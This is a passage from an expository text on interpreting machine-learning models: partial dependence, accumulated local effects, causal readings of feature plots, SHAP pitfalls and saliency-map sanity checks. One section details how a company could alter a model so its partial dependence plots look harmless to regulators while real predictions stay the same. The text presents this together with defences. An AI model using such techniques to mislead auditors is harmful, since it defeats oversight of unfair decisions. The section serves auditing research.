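Both predictions in a pair belong to the same patient, so what the other features add cancels out in the subtraction. In the blood-pressure example, every difference for salt is zero. An interval of width 0.1 contributes 0.1 for blood pressure and 0.05 for the dose, so the slopes are 0 for salt, 1 for blood pressure and 0.5 for the dose. The height of the curve is relative to the average prediction, so a value of −2 means that the feature's main effect at that point is to lower the prediction by 2.

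| Display | Height of the curve at x | Slope for salt S | Slope for blood pressure B | Slope for dose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Average prediction if every patient had the value x | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Individual curve | One patient's prediction if the value were x | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| M-plot | Average prediction for patients whose value is about x | 1.6 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Accumulated local effects | Accumulated change in the prediction, relative to the average | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
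| True effect on Y of raising the feature by one | – | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |

Partial dependence and accumulated local effects agree here because f is linear and extrapolates well. Apley tested them on a model that extrapolates poorly. He drew 200 cases in which two features were almost equal, so the data lay along a diagonal, and computed the target as X₁ + X₂². He then trained a regression tree with 100 leaves. The accumulated local effects came close to the true line and the true parabola. The partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values because they averaged in the tree's predictions for the corners with no data. The M-plots for the two features looked nearly the same, since each mixed both effects. In a second test, Apley trained a neural network on each of 50 new noisy samples. Accumulated local effects were accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too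 inaccurate to be of much use.

The method also takes little computation. It needs two predictions per case, however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence needs one per case for each grid value. With 50 grid values, partial dependence takes 25 times as many predictions.

Each interval of the curve uses different patients, so with strongly correlated features the curve supports only local statements. A reader can misinterpret it by following it from left to right as if it showed one patient whose blood pressure gradually rises. The number of intervals is a compromise, since too many make the curve shaky and too few hide real bends. The analyst also has to invent an order for features such as occupation, whose categories have no natural one.

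None of these curves shows by itself what would happen to patients. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, finds that partial dependence and accumulated local effects can both be interpreted causally, but only under additional assumptions about how the features influence one another.

### Opposite effects that cancel

An average curve can be flat even though the model depends heavily on the feature. Molnar and colleagues simulated this with three independent features, uniform between −1 and 1:

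Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂ (the last term only if X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

If X₃ is negative, raising X₂ by one lowers Y by 6. If X₃ is zero or more, raising X₂ by one raises Y by 6. X₃ is negative half of the time, so the average effect of X₂ is zero. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees on 1,000 cases and computed the curves on 200 of them. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was nearly flat, while the individual curves formed two groups, one sloping up and the other down. X₁ does not interact with any other feature. Its individual curves all rose together, and the average curve represented them well. Goldstein and colleagues had used almost the same equation in 2013, with boosted trees, and noted that even a scatter plot of the data shows the dependence that the average curve does not show.

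An importance score would have shown that X₂ matters. For a model that matched the equation exactly, shuffling X₂ would raise the squared error by 24, compared with 6 for X₁. A high importance score with a flat curve is therefore a reason to look at the individual curves.

In the derivative plot for the forest, the slopes varied most between cases where X₂ was close to 0. The two slopes in the equation differ by 12 at every value of X₂, so the greater variation near 0 comes from the forest.

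Individual curves show that X₂ interacts with another feature, but not which one. A two-feature partial dependence plot can identify it. The analyst sets both features to each pair of values in every record, averages the predictions for each pair and draws the averages as a heatmap. For X₂ and X₃, the colours change in one direction along X₂ in the half where X₃ is negative and in the opposite direction in the other half.

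Two-feature plots of accumulated local effects look like two-feature partial dependence plots, but they show only what remains after subtracting the two separate curves. For blood pressure and dose in f, the partial dependence plot is a tilted plane, b + 0.5d, and the accumulated-local-effects plot is zero everywhere because the model contains no interaction. The accumulated-local-effects plot is better for detecting an interaction, and the partial dependence plot is better for reading off a prediction. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the expected number at 30 °C and 80% humidity is a single point on the partial dependence plot, whereas with accumulated local effects the reader would have to add up values from three plots and the overall average. When the two features are correlated, many cells of the grid contain no cases, and the analyst has to grey them out or use the value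 of the nearest filled cell.

Regional plots also address this problem, by averaging over groups of similar cases instead of the whole dataset. *VINE* forms the groups by clustering individual curves with similar shapes. Grömping's stratified partial dependence plot groups cases by the values of a second feature, such as its quartiles, and draws a separate average for each group. In the simulation, separate curves for cases with negative X₃ and for the rest would show both effects clearly. Regional plots depend on finding the right groups, and two-feature plots depend on choosing the right pair of features. Neither works well for interactions among many features.

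### The dispute over accumulated local effects

Grömping objects that accumulated local effects give a misleading curve when features are both correlated and interacting. She uses a simple model with a product term:

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂

The feature x₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x₂ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The partial dependence curve for x₂ is a straight line with slope −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the correlation between x₁ and x₂. With a correlation of −0.9, the accumulated local effects are 2.3x₂ − 0.018x₂² plus a constant, so the curve flattens and then turns down. With a correlation of 0.9, the same model gives a curve that bends the other way, so the bend comes from the data.

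This happens because the slope for x₂ depends on x₁. When the correlation is −0.9, cases with x₂ = 40 have an average x₁ of 13.6 and a local slope of 0.86, while cases with x₂ = 60 have an average x₁ of 6.4 and a local slope of only 0.14. The curve correctly accumulates the slopes of the cases that exist at each value. Grömping considers it wrong for part of an interaction to enter one feature's curve merely because the features are correlated, and compares this to how M-plots mix in other features' effects.

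Apley had anticipated the objection with the model x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat at zero, and the accumulated local effects curve is the parabola ½ρ(x₁² − 1). (The 2016 paper omits the factor ½.) If ρ is large and positive, raising x₁ tends to raise the prediction for cases with positive x₁ and lower it for cases with negative x₁, so he suggests that the parabola may be more revealing. He also calls the debate largely academic, because nobody should interpret the curve for one feature in isolation when a strong interaction is present. Grömping replies that one could defend M-plots with the same reasoning.

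*Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) describes the clean breakdown of the model into separate functions as a key advantage of accumulated local effects. Apley proves that the curves, the two-feature surfaces and the higher-order terms add up to the model. But this does not settle the dispute, because a product of correlated features can be divided in more than one way that adds up. The bend correctly shows how the model responds around existing cases, but it misleads a reader who expects the curve to match the model's formula.

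Grömping acknowledges that partial dependence has a problem with extrapolation. She trained two random forests on data from her model with a correlation of −0.9, and both explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data. Over an even grid of feature values, which includes the corners with no data, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a correctly specified linear model. In the worse forest, the partial dependence curve for x₂ was almost flat, while the accumulated local effects had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range. Two models that fit the available data equally well can thus have quite different partial dependence curves.

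### What a single line leaves out

Most of these plots show one line but not how much it would vary. Molnar and colleagues simulated 100 cases with ten features. Only X₁ did not contribute to the target, so any slope in its curve was noise. They trained a random forest and drew one partial dependence curve for X₁. Then they redrew it ten times for the same forest, each time averaging over a different sample of 100 cases. Finally, they drew ten new samples and trained a new forest on each. The single curve could suggest an effect, but it did not show how much the curve varied between samples or between forests.

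As with importance scores, a claim about X₁ and the target requires retraining the model repeatedly, and chance slopes may then cancel out. Molnar and colleagues knew of confidence bands for partial dependence in probabilistic models, but they knew of no measure that works for every model and also for accumulated local effects. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* has since proposed ways to draw statistical inferences from accumulated local effects, along with an R package.

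Refitting a model on new samples does not help if the model is of the wrong kind. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the target was X₁² + X₂ − 5X₁X₂ plus noise. A linear model gave straight partial dependence curves, and would for any sample, because it cannot produce any other kind. A random forest overfitted and gave jagged curves. A support vector machine, which can fit smooth curves, had low errors on both training and test data, and its curves came closest to the true ones.

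### A model altered to look harmless

In its guidance, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to provide plots of how each feature relates to the target, according to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024). The paper shows that a company could alter its model so that the partial dependence plot for a sensitive feature looks flat, while nearly all predictions for real customers stay the same.

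The attack exploits the unrealistic records that partial dependence averages over. A plot for age includes 20-year-olds who have held a driving licence for 40 years. No such customer will ever ask for a price, so the company can choose the model's predictions for them freely. The altered model is:

a(x) = f(x) if the record looks real, and g(x) if it looks artificial

To tell the two apart, the attacker trains a classifier on the real data and on artificial records in which each feature's value is drawn independently of the others. The attacker then calculates the predictions g that bring the average to the desired height. At a given age, let λ be the share of records that look artificial, and ρ the original model's average prediction for the rest. The artificial records must then receive the prediction

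g = [desired height − (1 − λ)ρ] ÷ λ

Suppose half of the records for age 20 look artificial, the others have an average predicted claim rate of 0.3, and the company wants the plot to show 0.2. The model must return 0.1 for the artificial half. The plot is calculated correctly, since 0.2 is the altered model's average prediction. To manipulate plots for several features at once, the attacker adds a second classifier that identifies which feature the analyst has changed.

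Xin and colleagues tested the attack on two real datasets, aiming to produce a flat line. The first contains 99,918 French car insurance records, for which boosted trees predicted the number of claims from 14 features. The attack targeted the value of the vehicle and the driver's age, which had a correlation of 0.92 with how long the driver had held a licence. The second contains fewer than 6,000 people from the COMPAS records in Florida. A neural network predicted whether they would reoffend within two years, and the attack targeted age and race. The strongest correlation between age and any other feature in this dataset was only −0.58.

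The attack flattened the plots in both datasets, and Xin and colleagues report that the altered models kept almost all of the original predictions. The others changed because the classifier mistakes some real people's records for artificial ones. The attacker can make the classifier label more records as artificial, which gives more control over the plot but changes more real predictions.

The attack can work without strong correlations between features. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, it flattened the plot for a feature that affected the target and produced a rising line for one that did not. The altered model kept 92% of the original predictions on average. Permutation importance also rose considerably for the irrelevant feature, because shuffling creates unrealistic records too.

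As a first defence, Xin and colleagues propose drawing the individual curves along with the average. In the COMPAS data, a plot of all the individual curves showed obvious anomalies after the attack. Plotting only the 10th and 90th percentile curves, as an analyst might do to keep the plot tidy, revealed much less, and a more careful attacker might be able to hide the anomalies altogether. A regulator can also ask for the correlations between all the features, to see how far an attacker could manipulate the plots, or approximate the model's predictions with an additive model and compare its curves with the partial dependence plots. A discrepancy between them may be a reason for suspicion.

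Accumulated local effects should be harder to manipulate in this way, because they query the model close to real cases, where the altered model mostly returns its original predictions. But an attacker who knew that a regulator would use them might look for a different weakness. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to establish that a model treats a sensitive feature fairly, and they prefer that companies use readable models where these are about as accurate. Their attack assumes that the regulator can query the model but cannot inspect its code, which would reveal the classifier and the substitute predictions.

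## When can a feature summary be read as the effect of changing the feature?

A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction when an analyst gives every case the same value of one feature. A doctor would usually rather know the average outcome if every patient really had that value. Zhao and Hastie worked out when these two averages are equal. They noticed that the formula for partial dependence has the same form as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects without an experiment.

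### The back-door adjustment formula

The two formulas are:

partial dependence: PDⱼ(x) = ∫ f(x, c) dP(c)

back-door adjustment: E[Y | do(Xⱼ = x)] = ∫ E[Y | Xⱼ = x, C = c] dP(c)

In the first formula, c stands for the values of all the model's other features. In the second, C is the set of variables the analyst adjusts for, and do(Xⱼ = x) is an intervention that sets the feature to x for everyone. A model trained to minimise squared error approximates the average outcome for given feature values, so if C consists of the model's other features, the two right-hand sides are equal up to the model's errors.

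Both formulas remove confounding by averaging over c as it occurs in the whole population, not just among the cases with the value x. In a simulation from Dassen's *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, a confounder Z affects both the feature and the outcome, with X = Z + noise and Y = X + Z + noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, cases with an X one unit higher also have a Z that is 0.97 higher on average, so their Y is 1.97 higher. Raising X by one unit from outside would leave Z unchanged and raise Y by only 1. Averaging over the same distribution of Z at every value of X gives this effect of 1.

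Pearl's formula holds if C meets the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- C contains nothing that the feature affects, whether directly or through other variables.
- C blocks every back-door path between the feature and the outcome.

A back-door path is a series of arrows in the causal graph, followed in either direction, that starts with an arrow pointing into the feature and ends at the outcome. It typically runs through a common cause. Adjusting for a variable on the path blocks it, unless that variable is a collider on the path. A collider blocks the path without adjustment, and adjusting for it or one of its effects opens the path.

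A variable can be a confounder on one path and a collider on another. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, adjusting for such a variable closes the first path but opens the second, so the analyst also has to adjust for another variable on the second path. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes a simpler choice. If the data include every variable in the graph, adjusting for all the direct causes of the feature is enough.

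Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading requires a model that predicts well, enough causal knowledge to establish that the back-door criterion holds, and a suitable plot, such as partial dependence or individual curves. An analyst can produce the plot with software and check the model's predictions on test data, but the causal knowledge has to come from outside the model.

### Choosing features for the blood-pressure model

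With all three features, the model is f = B + 0.5D, and its curve for blood pressure has a slope of 1, although the true effect is 2. The criterion fails because the dose is a consequence of severity and therefore also of blood pressure. Without the dose, the best model is f = 2B, and its curve for blood pressure has the correct slope of 2. Blood pressure does not affect salt, the only other feature left, and salt affects severity only through blood pressure, so no back-door path is open and the criterion holds.

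The curve for salt is flat in both models because both include blood pressure, which is a mediator. The criterion excludes blood pressure because it is a consequence of salt. To get the total effect of 1.6, the analyst has to drop blood pressure too, so each feature needs its own model. No choice of features can make the curve for the dose causal, because the arrow runs from severity to the dose. That arrow is itself a back-door path, and there is no variable on it to adjust for.

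Each of these corrections makes the predictions worse. Nastl and Hardt (2024) found a similar conflict on real prediction tasks. Models that used all the available features were more accurate in every task than models restricted to features that influence the target, both on familiar data and in new settings. Developers who want good predictions therefore have good reason to keep features like the dose. A "good model" in Zhao and Hastie's sense is one that is accurate for the right set of features, rather than the most accurate model available.

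Dassen tested the criterion with random forests, using three noise levels and three sample sizes. In the simulation with the confounder, the partial dependence curves were close to the true intervention curve except at the extremes, where data were scarce. This case has a back-door path through Z, although Dassen says it has none. The curves are right because Z is in the model.

In another simulation, X affected Y only through a mediator Z. The true effect of X was 1, but a perfect model would have had a flat curve for X because it would have used only Z. The forests' curves weren't flat, but they were much less steep than the true effect, and in four of the nine settings they sloped downwards. Dassen doesn't explain this. The upward slopes probably arose because X and Z were almost identical when there was little noise, so the trees could split on X instead of Z. That would also explain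 why the curves came closest to the true effect at the lowest noise level. If so, they came close because the forests used a feature that the best model would have ignored.

### House prices in Boston

Zhao and Hastie applied their approach to data on 506 areas in and around Boston. Economists had collected the data in the 1970s to estimate what people would pay for clean air. The outcome was the median home value in each area, and the feature of interest was the concentration of nitrogen oxides. The other features included crime, the number of rooms, the age of the houses and the distance to employment centres.

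To interpret the curves causally, they assumed that pollution does not affect any of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. They state that these assumptions rest only on their own judgment. The first may be wrong, because polluted air could drive richer residents away and so raise the proportion of poorer residents, which is one of those features.

In the partial dependence plots for a random forest, boosted trees and a Bayesian model made of trees, the predicted house price hardly responded to pollution until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, at which point the price dropped. The plots did not support the original study's assumption that the value of a house changes smoothly with air quality. The random forest's individual curves all dropped at about the same point and had similar shapes, which suggests that the effect does not depend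 much on an area's other characteristics.

The agreement between the models is weak evidence of a causal effect, because all three were trained on the same 506 areas. If the most polluted areas had another disadvantage that nobody recorded, every model would show the drop. Zhao and Hastie say the drop may be due to remaining confounding and needs further investigation. The Bayesian model's curve also looks odd at concentrations between 0.6 and 0.7, and they advise looking for the source of a spurious association when a curve looks like this.

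In the raw data, homes further from employment centres were generally worth more, but the random forest's individual curves fell with distance, mainly within the two units closest to the centres. Zhao and Hastie attribute this to the difference between the total effect of distance and its controlled direct effect, which is the effect when the mediators are held at chosen values.

Nothing else in the data is likely to determine an area's location, so they take the raw trend as the total effect. Living near the centre may, for example, lower prices by exposing residents to more crime. The individual curves hold crime and the other features fixed, and suggest that people pay more to live close to work when areas are otherwise alike.

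The direct effect requires more assumptions than the total effect. According to *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025), adjusting for a consequence of the feature can open spurious paths as well as block part of the effect. If something unrecorded, such as the quality of local government, affects both crime and house prices, then crime is a collider between distance and that cause. Holding crime fixed would mix the influence of local government into the curve for distance. The reversal is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about what buyers want, but the data do not establish it.

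In two other datasets, adjusting for the other features made apparent effects much smaller. Among 398 car models, acceleration was strongly correlated with fuel economy, but the partial dependence curves were nearly flat, and their direction differed among the three algorithms. In a dataset of almost 40,000 online news articles, the tone of a headline was associated with differences of up to 30% in the number of shares, while the partial dependence curve showed an effect of no more than 10%. The smaller estimate is causal only if the data include every important common cause of headline tone and shares.

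Zhao and Hastie stress that the plots should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. People who collect data for prediction seldom consider the back-door criterion, and checking it afterwards can take a lot of expertise. Zhao and Hastie recommend using the plots to suggest causal hypotheses for a better study to test. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, gives the simpler advice not to use partial dependence for causal questions, because it shows association. That is a sensible default for models whose developers chose the features only for accuracy.

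### Causal dependence plots

Dropping mediators is not always an option, since an auditor or a doctor may have to work with a finished model. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2024), deal with this by combining the finished model with a separate causal model of its features. To draw a plot for one feature, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Write down equations for how the features affect one another.
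2. Choose a value for the feature, and use the equations to work out what each patient's other features would become.
3. Run the predictive model on the resulting records and average the predictions.
4. Repeat this for other values of the feature and join the points.

This produces a total dependence curve. For a natural direct dependence curve, the analyst changes the feature but keeps everything downstream of it at its recorded value. For a natural indirect dependence curve, the analyst lets the downstream features change but gives the predictive model the recorded value of the feature itself.

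The table gives the slopes for f = B + 0.5D. The causal model has two equations, B = 0.8S + noise and D = 2B + noise.

| Feature | Direct | Indirect | Total | True effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt S | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Blood pressure B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Drug dose D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total curves for salt and blood pressure are correct even though the model contains both a mediator and a consequence of the target. For example, raising blood pressure by 1 raises the prediction by 1 directly and raises the dose by 2, which adds 0.5 × 2 = 1, for a total of 2. This equals the true effect because the model's error, 0.5E − 0.5V, does not change when someone changes salt or blood pressure, so the prediction and the outcome change by the same amount.

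The curve for the dose correctly shows that a higher dose raises the prediction, but a higher dose does not raise the severity. The causal model doesn't show this difference because it describes only the features, with the dose as an effect of blood pressure.

Loftus and colleagues prove that the natural direct curves are identical to individual conditional expectation curves, so their average is the ordinary partial dependence curve. Returning every downstream feature to its recorded value leaves a record in which only the chosen feature has changed, which is the record the older methods use. Partial dependence can therefore always be interpreted causally, as the feature's direct effect on the model's output. This need not be an effect on the outcome, which Loftus and colleagues call the theorem's most important limitation.

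Their main example shows how far the curves can differ. Parents' income determines school funding, and both affect graduates' starting salaries:

funding = 2 × income³ + noise

salary = funding − income² + noise

A higher income lowers the salary if funding is held fixed, but if funding can respond, it raises the salary once income is above one third of a unit. For a random forest trained on these data, the total curve rose strongly, while the partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP plots all showed a weaker rise.

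The forest's direct curve also rose, although the true direct effect of income is negative. The forest had learned the wrong function, and using a correct causal model of the features did not fix that. Ordinary plots of the forest's errors against income and funding showed no trend. Loftus and colleagues revealed the mistake by changing income in the causal model and recalculating the errors.

For real measurements of proteins in human cells, the total curve for one protein's effect on the prediction rose, while the partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP plots fell. A biologist who planned an experiment from these three plots might expect the prediction to move the wrong way. However, the total curve depended on a published causal graph of the proteins, and such graphs are rarely available. For a breast tumour dataset, Loftus and colleagues used an algorithm to infer the graph,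 but it could not determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse. The total curve for cell shape depended on the direction of this effect. Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curves for all the plausible graphs, which at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of graph.

The method also works for variables that are in the causal model but not in the predictive one. An auditor could use it to see how predictions would respond to a sensitive attribute the model never receives. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025) instead learn a graph of what drives a model's predictions, allowing for unmeasured confounders among the features. Shapley values raise the same problem of how the other features should respond when one changes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic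 Causal Inference* (2025) points out that the conditional version lets a person's education affect their age, although changing someone's education does not change their age.

Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, measured how much it matters whether other features respond when one changes. In a simulated factory, batch size affected both the number of workers and energy consumption, but the number of workers had no effect on energy consumption. The number of workers still had substantial importance in ordinary models. A second group of models predicted each variable only from its direct causes in the causal graph. Neither group performed consistently better on normal test data.

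Zapata Gonzalez then asked how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. The best ordinary model's total error was 8.7% of the true consumption, while the graph-based models' errors ranged from 0.3% to 6.2%. The graph-based models had the advantage of being given the correct graph, and they were not tested with a wrong one. They also did better on four benchmark datasets, but their errors there were still above 100%, which is worse than always predicting zero.

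### A simulated subscription business

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* (2021), an article in the documentation of the SHAP software, shows what can go wrong when nobody checks for confounding. In it, Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a company that wants more subscription renewals. They wrote the equations, so they knew the true effect of every feature.

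An xgboost model predicted renewal from eight features. The company had no record of how much customers needed the product or how many bugs they had encountered. According to the SHAP values, the discount, advertising spend and the number of reported bugs were the most important features. Customers who reported more bugs seemed more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts seemed less likely to. Reading these patterns as the effects of changing the features would imply that the company could increase renewals by adding bugs and cancelling discounts.

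Unmeasured need for the product explains both patterns. Customers who need it more use it more, report more of the bugs they find and renew more often, and the sales staff offer them smaller discounts. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. Raising the discount from zero to the maximum of 50% adds 0.175 to the log odds of renewal, but one more unit of need adds about 1.26. Confounding by need therefore reverses the apparent effect of the discount.

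Advertising spend had no effect either, although SHAP showed a positive one. Here the company had recorded the confounders. The company spent more on customers who used the product a lot or had recently received an upgrade, and both of these raise the chance of renewal. Like many algorithms, xgboost favours simpler models, so it used advertising spend as a summary of the two real causes. This mistake is more dangerous than the one about bugs because it sounds plausible that advertising increases renewals, so people are unlikely to question it.

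Double machine learning can correct for confounders that are in the data. It takes three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each model's predictions from the real values, and estimate how the leftover outcome changes with the leftover feature.

In the blood-pressure example, suppose an analyst adjusts for salt to estimate the effect of blood pressure on severity. Salt predicts 0.8S of the blood pressure, leaving 0.6U, and 1.6S of the severity, leaving 1.2U + E. The slope between these residuals is 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2, the true effect. If the analyst also adjusts for the dose, the slope is 1, as in the full predictive model. The method allows flexible models in the first two steps, but the analyst still has to choose which variables to adjust for.

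Double machine learning found no evidence that advertising spend has an effect (P = 0.85). This P-value alone shows only that the data are compatible with zero effect, but the simulation confirms that zero is correct. The method also needs some variation in the feature that the confounders do not explain. For fixed usage and upgrades, advertising spend varied only through a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99.

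The method failed for the discount. It estimated a large negative effect even after adjusting for all seven other features, because none of them measures need. Nothing in the data indicated this problem. SHAP's bar chart can group features that carry similar information about the outcome, and this grouping suggested adjusting for usage and upgrades when estimating the effect of advertising. But the discount and the number of reported bugs looked fairly independent of the other recorded features.

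| Feature | SHAP values | Double machine learning | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Not tried | Positive |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Not tried | Positive |
| Advertising spend | Positive | No evidence of an effect | None |
| Discount | Negative | Strongly negative | Slightly positive |
| Bugs reported | Positive | Not tried | None |

SHAP described the economy's effect correctly because the simulation draws the economy's value at random, independently of everything else that affects renewal, and the economy does not affect any other feature. Sales calls are also random, but they lead to further interactions with the customer, which the model includes as a separate feature. In the simulation's equations, each call adds 0.035 to the log odds directly, 0.105 through an additional interaction and about 0.126 by increasing the customer's need. The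 model attributed much of this effect to interactions. Double machine learning would also leave out the part that passes through interactions if the analyst adjusted for them. A model with sales calls as its only feature came closer to the true effect.

An analyst who does not know the causal graph may not be able to tell a confounder from a consequence. Dillon and colleagues suggest that when in doubt, it is generally safer to adjust, because unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split real effects, while missing a confounder tends to create false ones. This advice is reasonable for mediators but not for colliders, such as blood glucose in the breakfast example.

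### What a randomised experiment adds

If the company assigned discounts by lottery, customers with large and small discounts would have the same need for the product on average. The difference in their renewal rates would then estimate the discount's effect, even though nobody had measured need. Dillon and colleagues obtained their true effects similarly, by rerunning the simulation with a feature set to the same value for every customer. By their equations, going from no discount to 50% would raise the renewal rate by roughly three percentage points. The company would need several thousand customers to detect an effect this small reliably, but the estimate would at least tend to have the right sign.

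Dillon and colleagues describe partially randomised designs for companies that cannot run a full experiment. If a company cannot force customers to try a new product feature, it can send a random selection of them an email encouraging it, and use the email to estimate the effect of trying the feature. If a new offer reaches groups at different times, the company can compare how renewals change in each group. If only customers above a revenue threshold qualify, it can compare those just above with those just below. These designs also rely on assumptions, for example that the email affects renewal only by getting people to try the feature.

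Randomising a feature in an experiment gives its average total effect on the people who took part. In the blood-pressure example, this would give 1.6 for salt and 0 for the dose, whatever other variables the hospital had recorded. But if the analyst trained a model on the data from the salt experiment and again included blood pressure, the best model would still be 2B, and its partial dependence curve for salt would still be flat.

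## What do heatmaps over pixels and words show?

An image classifier treats every pixel as a feature, so an attribution method returns 10,000 numbers for a photograph of just 100 by 100 pixels. Researchers display these numbers as a heatmap, also called a saliency map, and do the same for the words of a text. Most heatmaps show either gradients, which are the slopes of the model's output with respect to its inputs, or attention weights, which the model computes internally when it combines information from different words.

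### Gradients and baselines

The gradient of a pixel, ∂F/∂xᵢ, measures how fast the model's score F for a class changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. For a linear model such as f = B + 0.5D, the gradients are the weights.

A feature can have a gradient of zero even though the output depends on it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would leave the feature blank, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

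Their method, integrated gradients, therefore collects slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of the features, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α going from 0 to 1

The integral is the average slope along the line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line to x = 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With a baseline of 1, the slope is 0 throughout, so the contribution is 0. The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral for one image.

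The baseline can change the whole map. Take an image of two pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a model that detects edges by subtracting the right pixel from the left one. The slopes are 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right pixel, whatever the image. If the left pixel is white and the right one black, the score is 1, and integrated gradients gives these contributions:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Left pixel (white) | Right pixel (black) |
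|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 | (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 |
| Grey image | 0 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |
| White image | 0 | (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 | (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for object recognition and advise developers to check that the baseline's score is close to zero. All three baselines pass this check, yet the first map highlights only the white pixel and the last highlights only the black one. With a black baseline, a black pixel never gets credit. This could matter in chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a collapsed lung can appear as a dark area.

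The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. For a model that returns the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to the first feature, while Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers report such choices along with the map.

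### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks process an image in layers, each of which produces a stack of feature maps, or grids showing how strongly a certain pattern occurs in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer:

1. Calculate the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the slopes within each feature map. This gives the map's weight, αₖ.
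3. Multiply each feature map Aᵏ by its weight, add up the results and replace negative values with zero.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image.

The third step computes max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), which removes evidence against the class. A cell with a weighted sum of −0.5 therefore looks the same as a cell that had no influence. The display also has a low resolution, so a red patch indicates a region, not individual pixels. *CheXpert* (2019), the paper that introduced a large set of chest X-rays, notes the low resolution of its own maps.

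Many networks calculate a class score by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that in such a network the heatmap is an exact rearrangement of the score. Its cells add up to the score, apart from a constant, before the third step sets negative values to zero. The heatmap shows which regions the score came from, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

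### Randomising a model's weights

A heatmap that describes a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and on smaller networks for images of digits and clothes. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input, and recalculated the maps at each stage.

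Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, which gives crisp outlines. If the outline of a bird is the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't show what the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which produces similar pictures without a model.

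With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several stages, and the ranking of the pixels by the size of their contributions stayed similar. But the signs of the contributions changed, and the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remained visible because the method multiplies the average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, a black baseline gives every background pixel a contribution of zero whatever the network's weights, so the map always shows the digit's shape.

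In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. The networks reproduced these labels for over 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new images. Several methods still produced maps that an analyst might have accepted as legitimate.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images confounds the first test. If a picture contains a single centred digit, a random network may also respond mainly to the digit, and then its map resembles the trained network's because both are correct. They designed tasks in which only part of the image determines the label. In one, each image combined two photographs in random positions, and only one photograph mattered. The Guided Backpropagation maps of a network trained on this task highlighted the relevant photograph, while those of an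 untrained network highlighted both.

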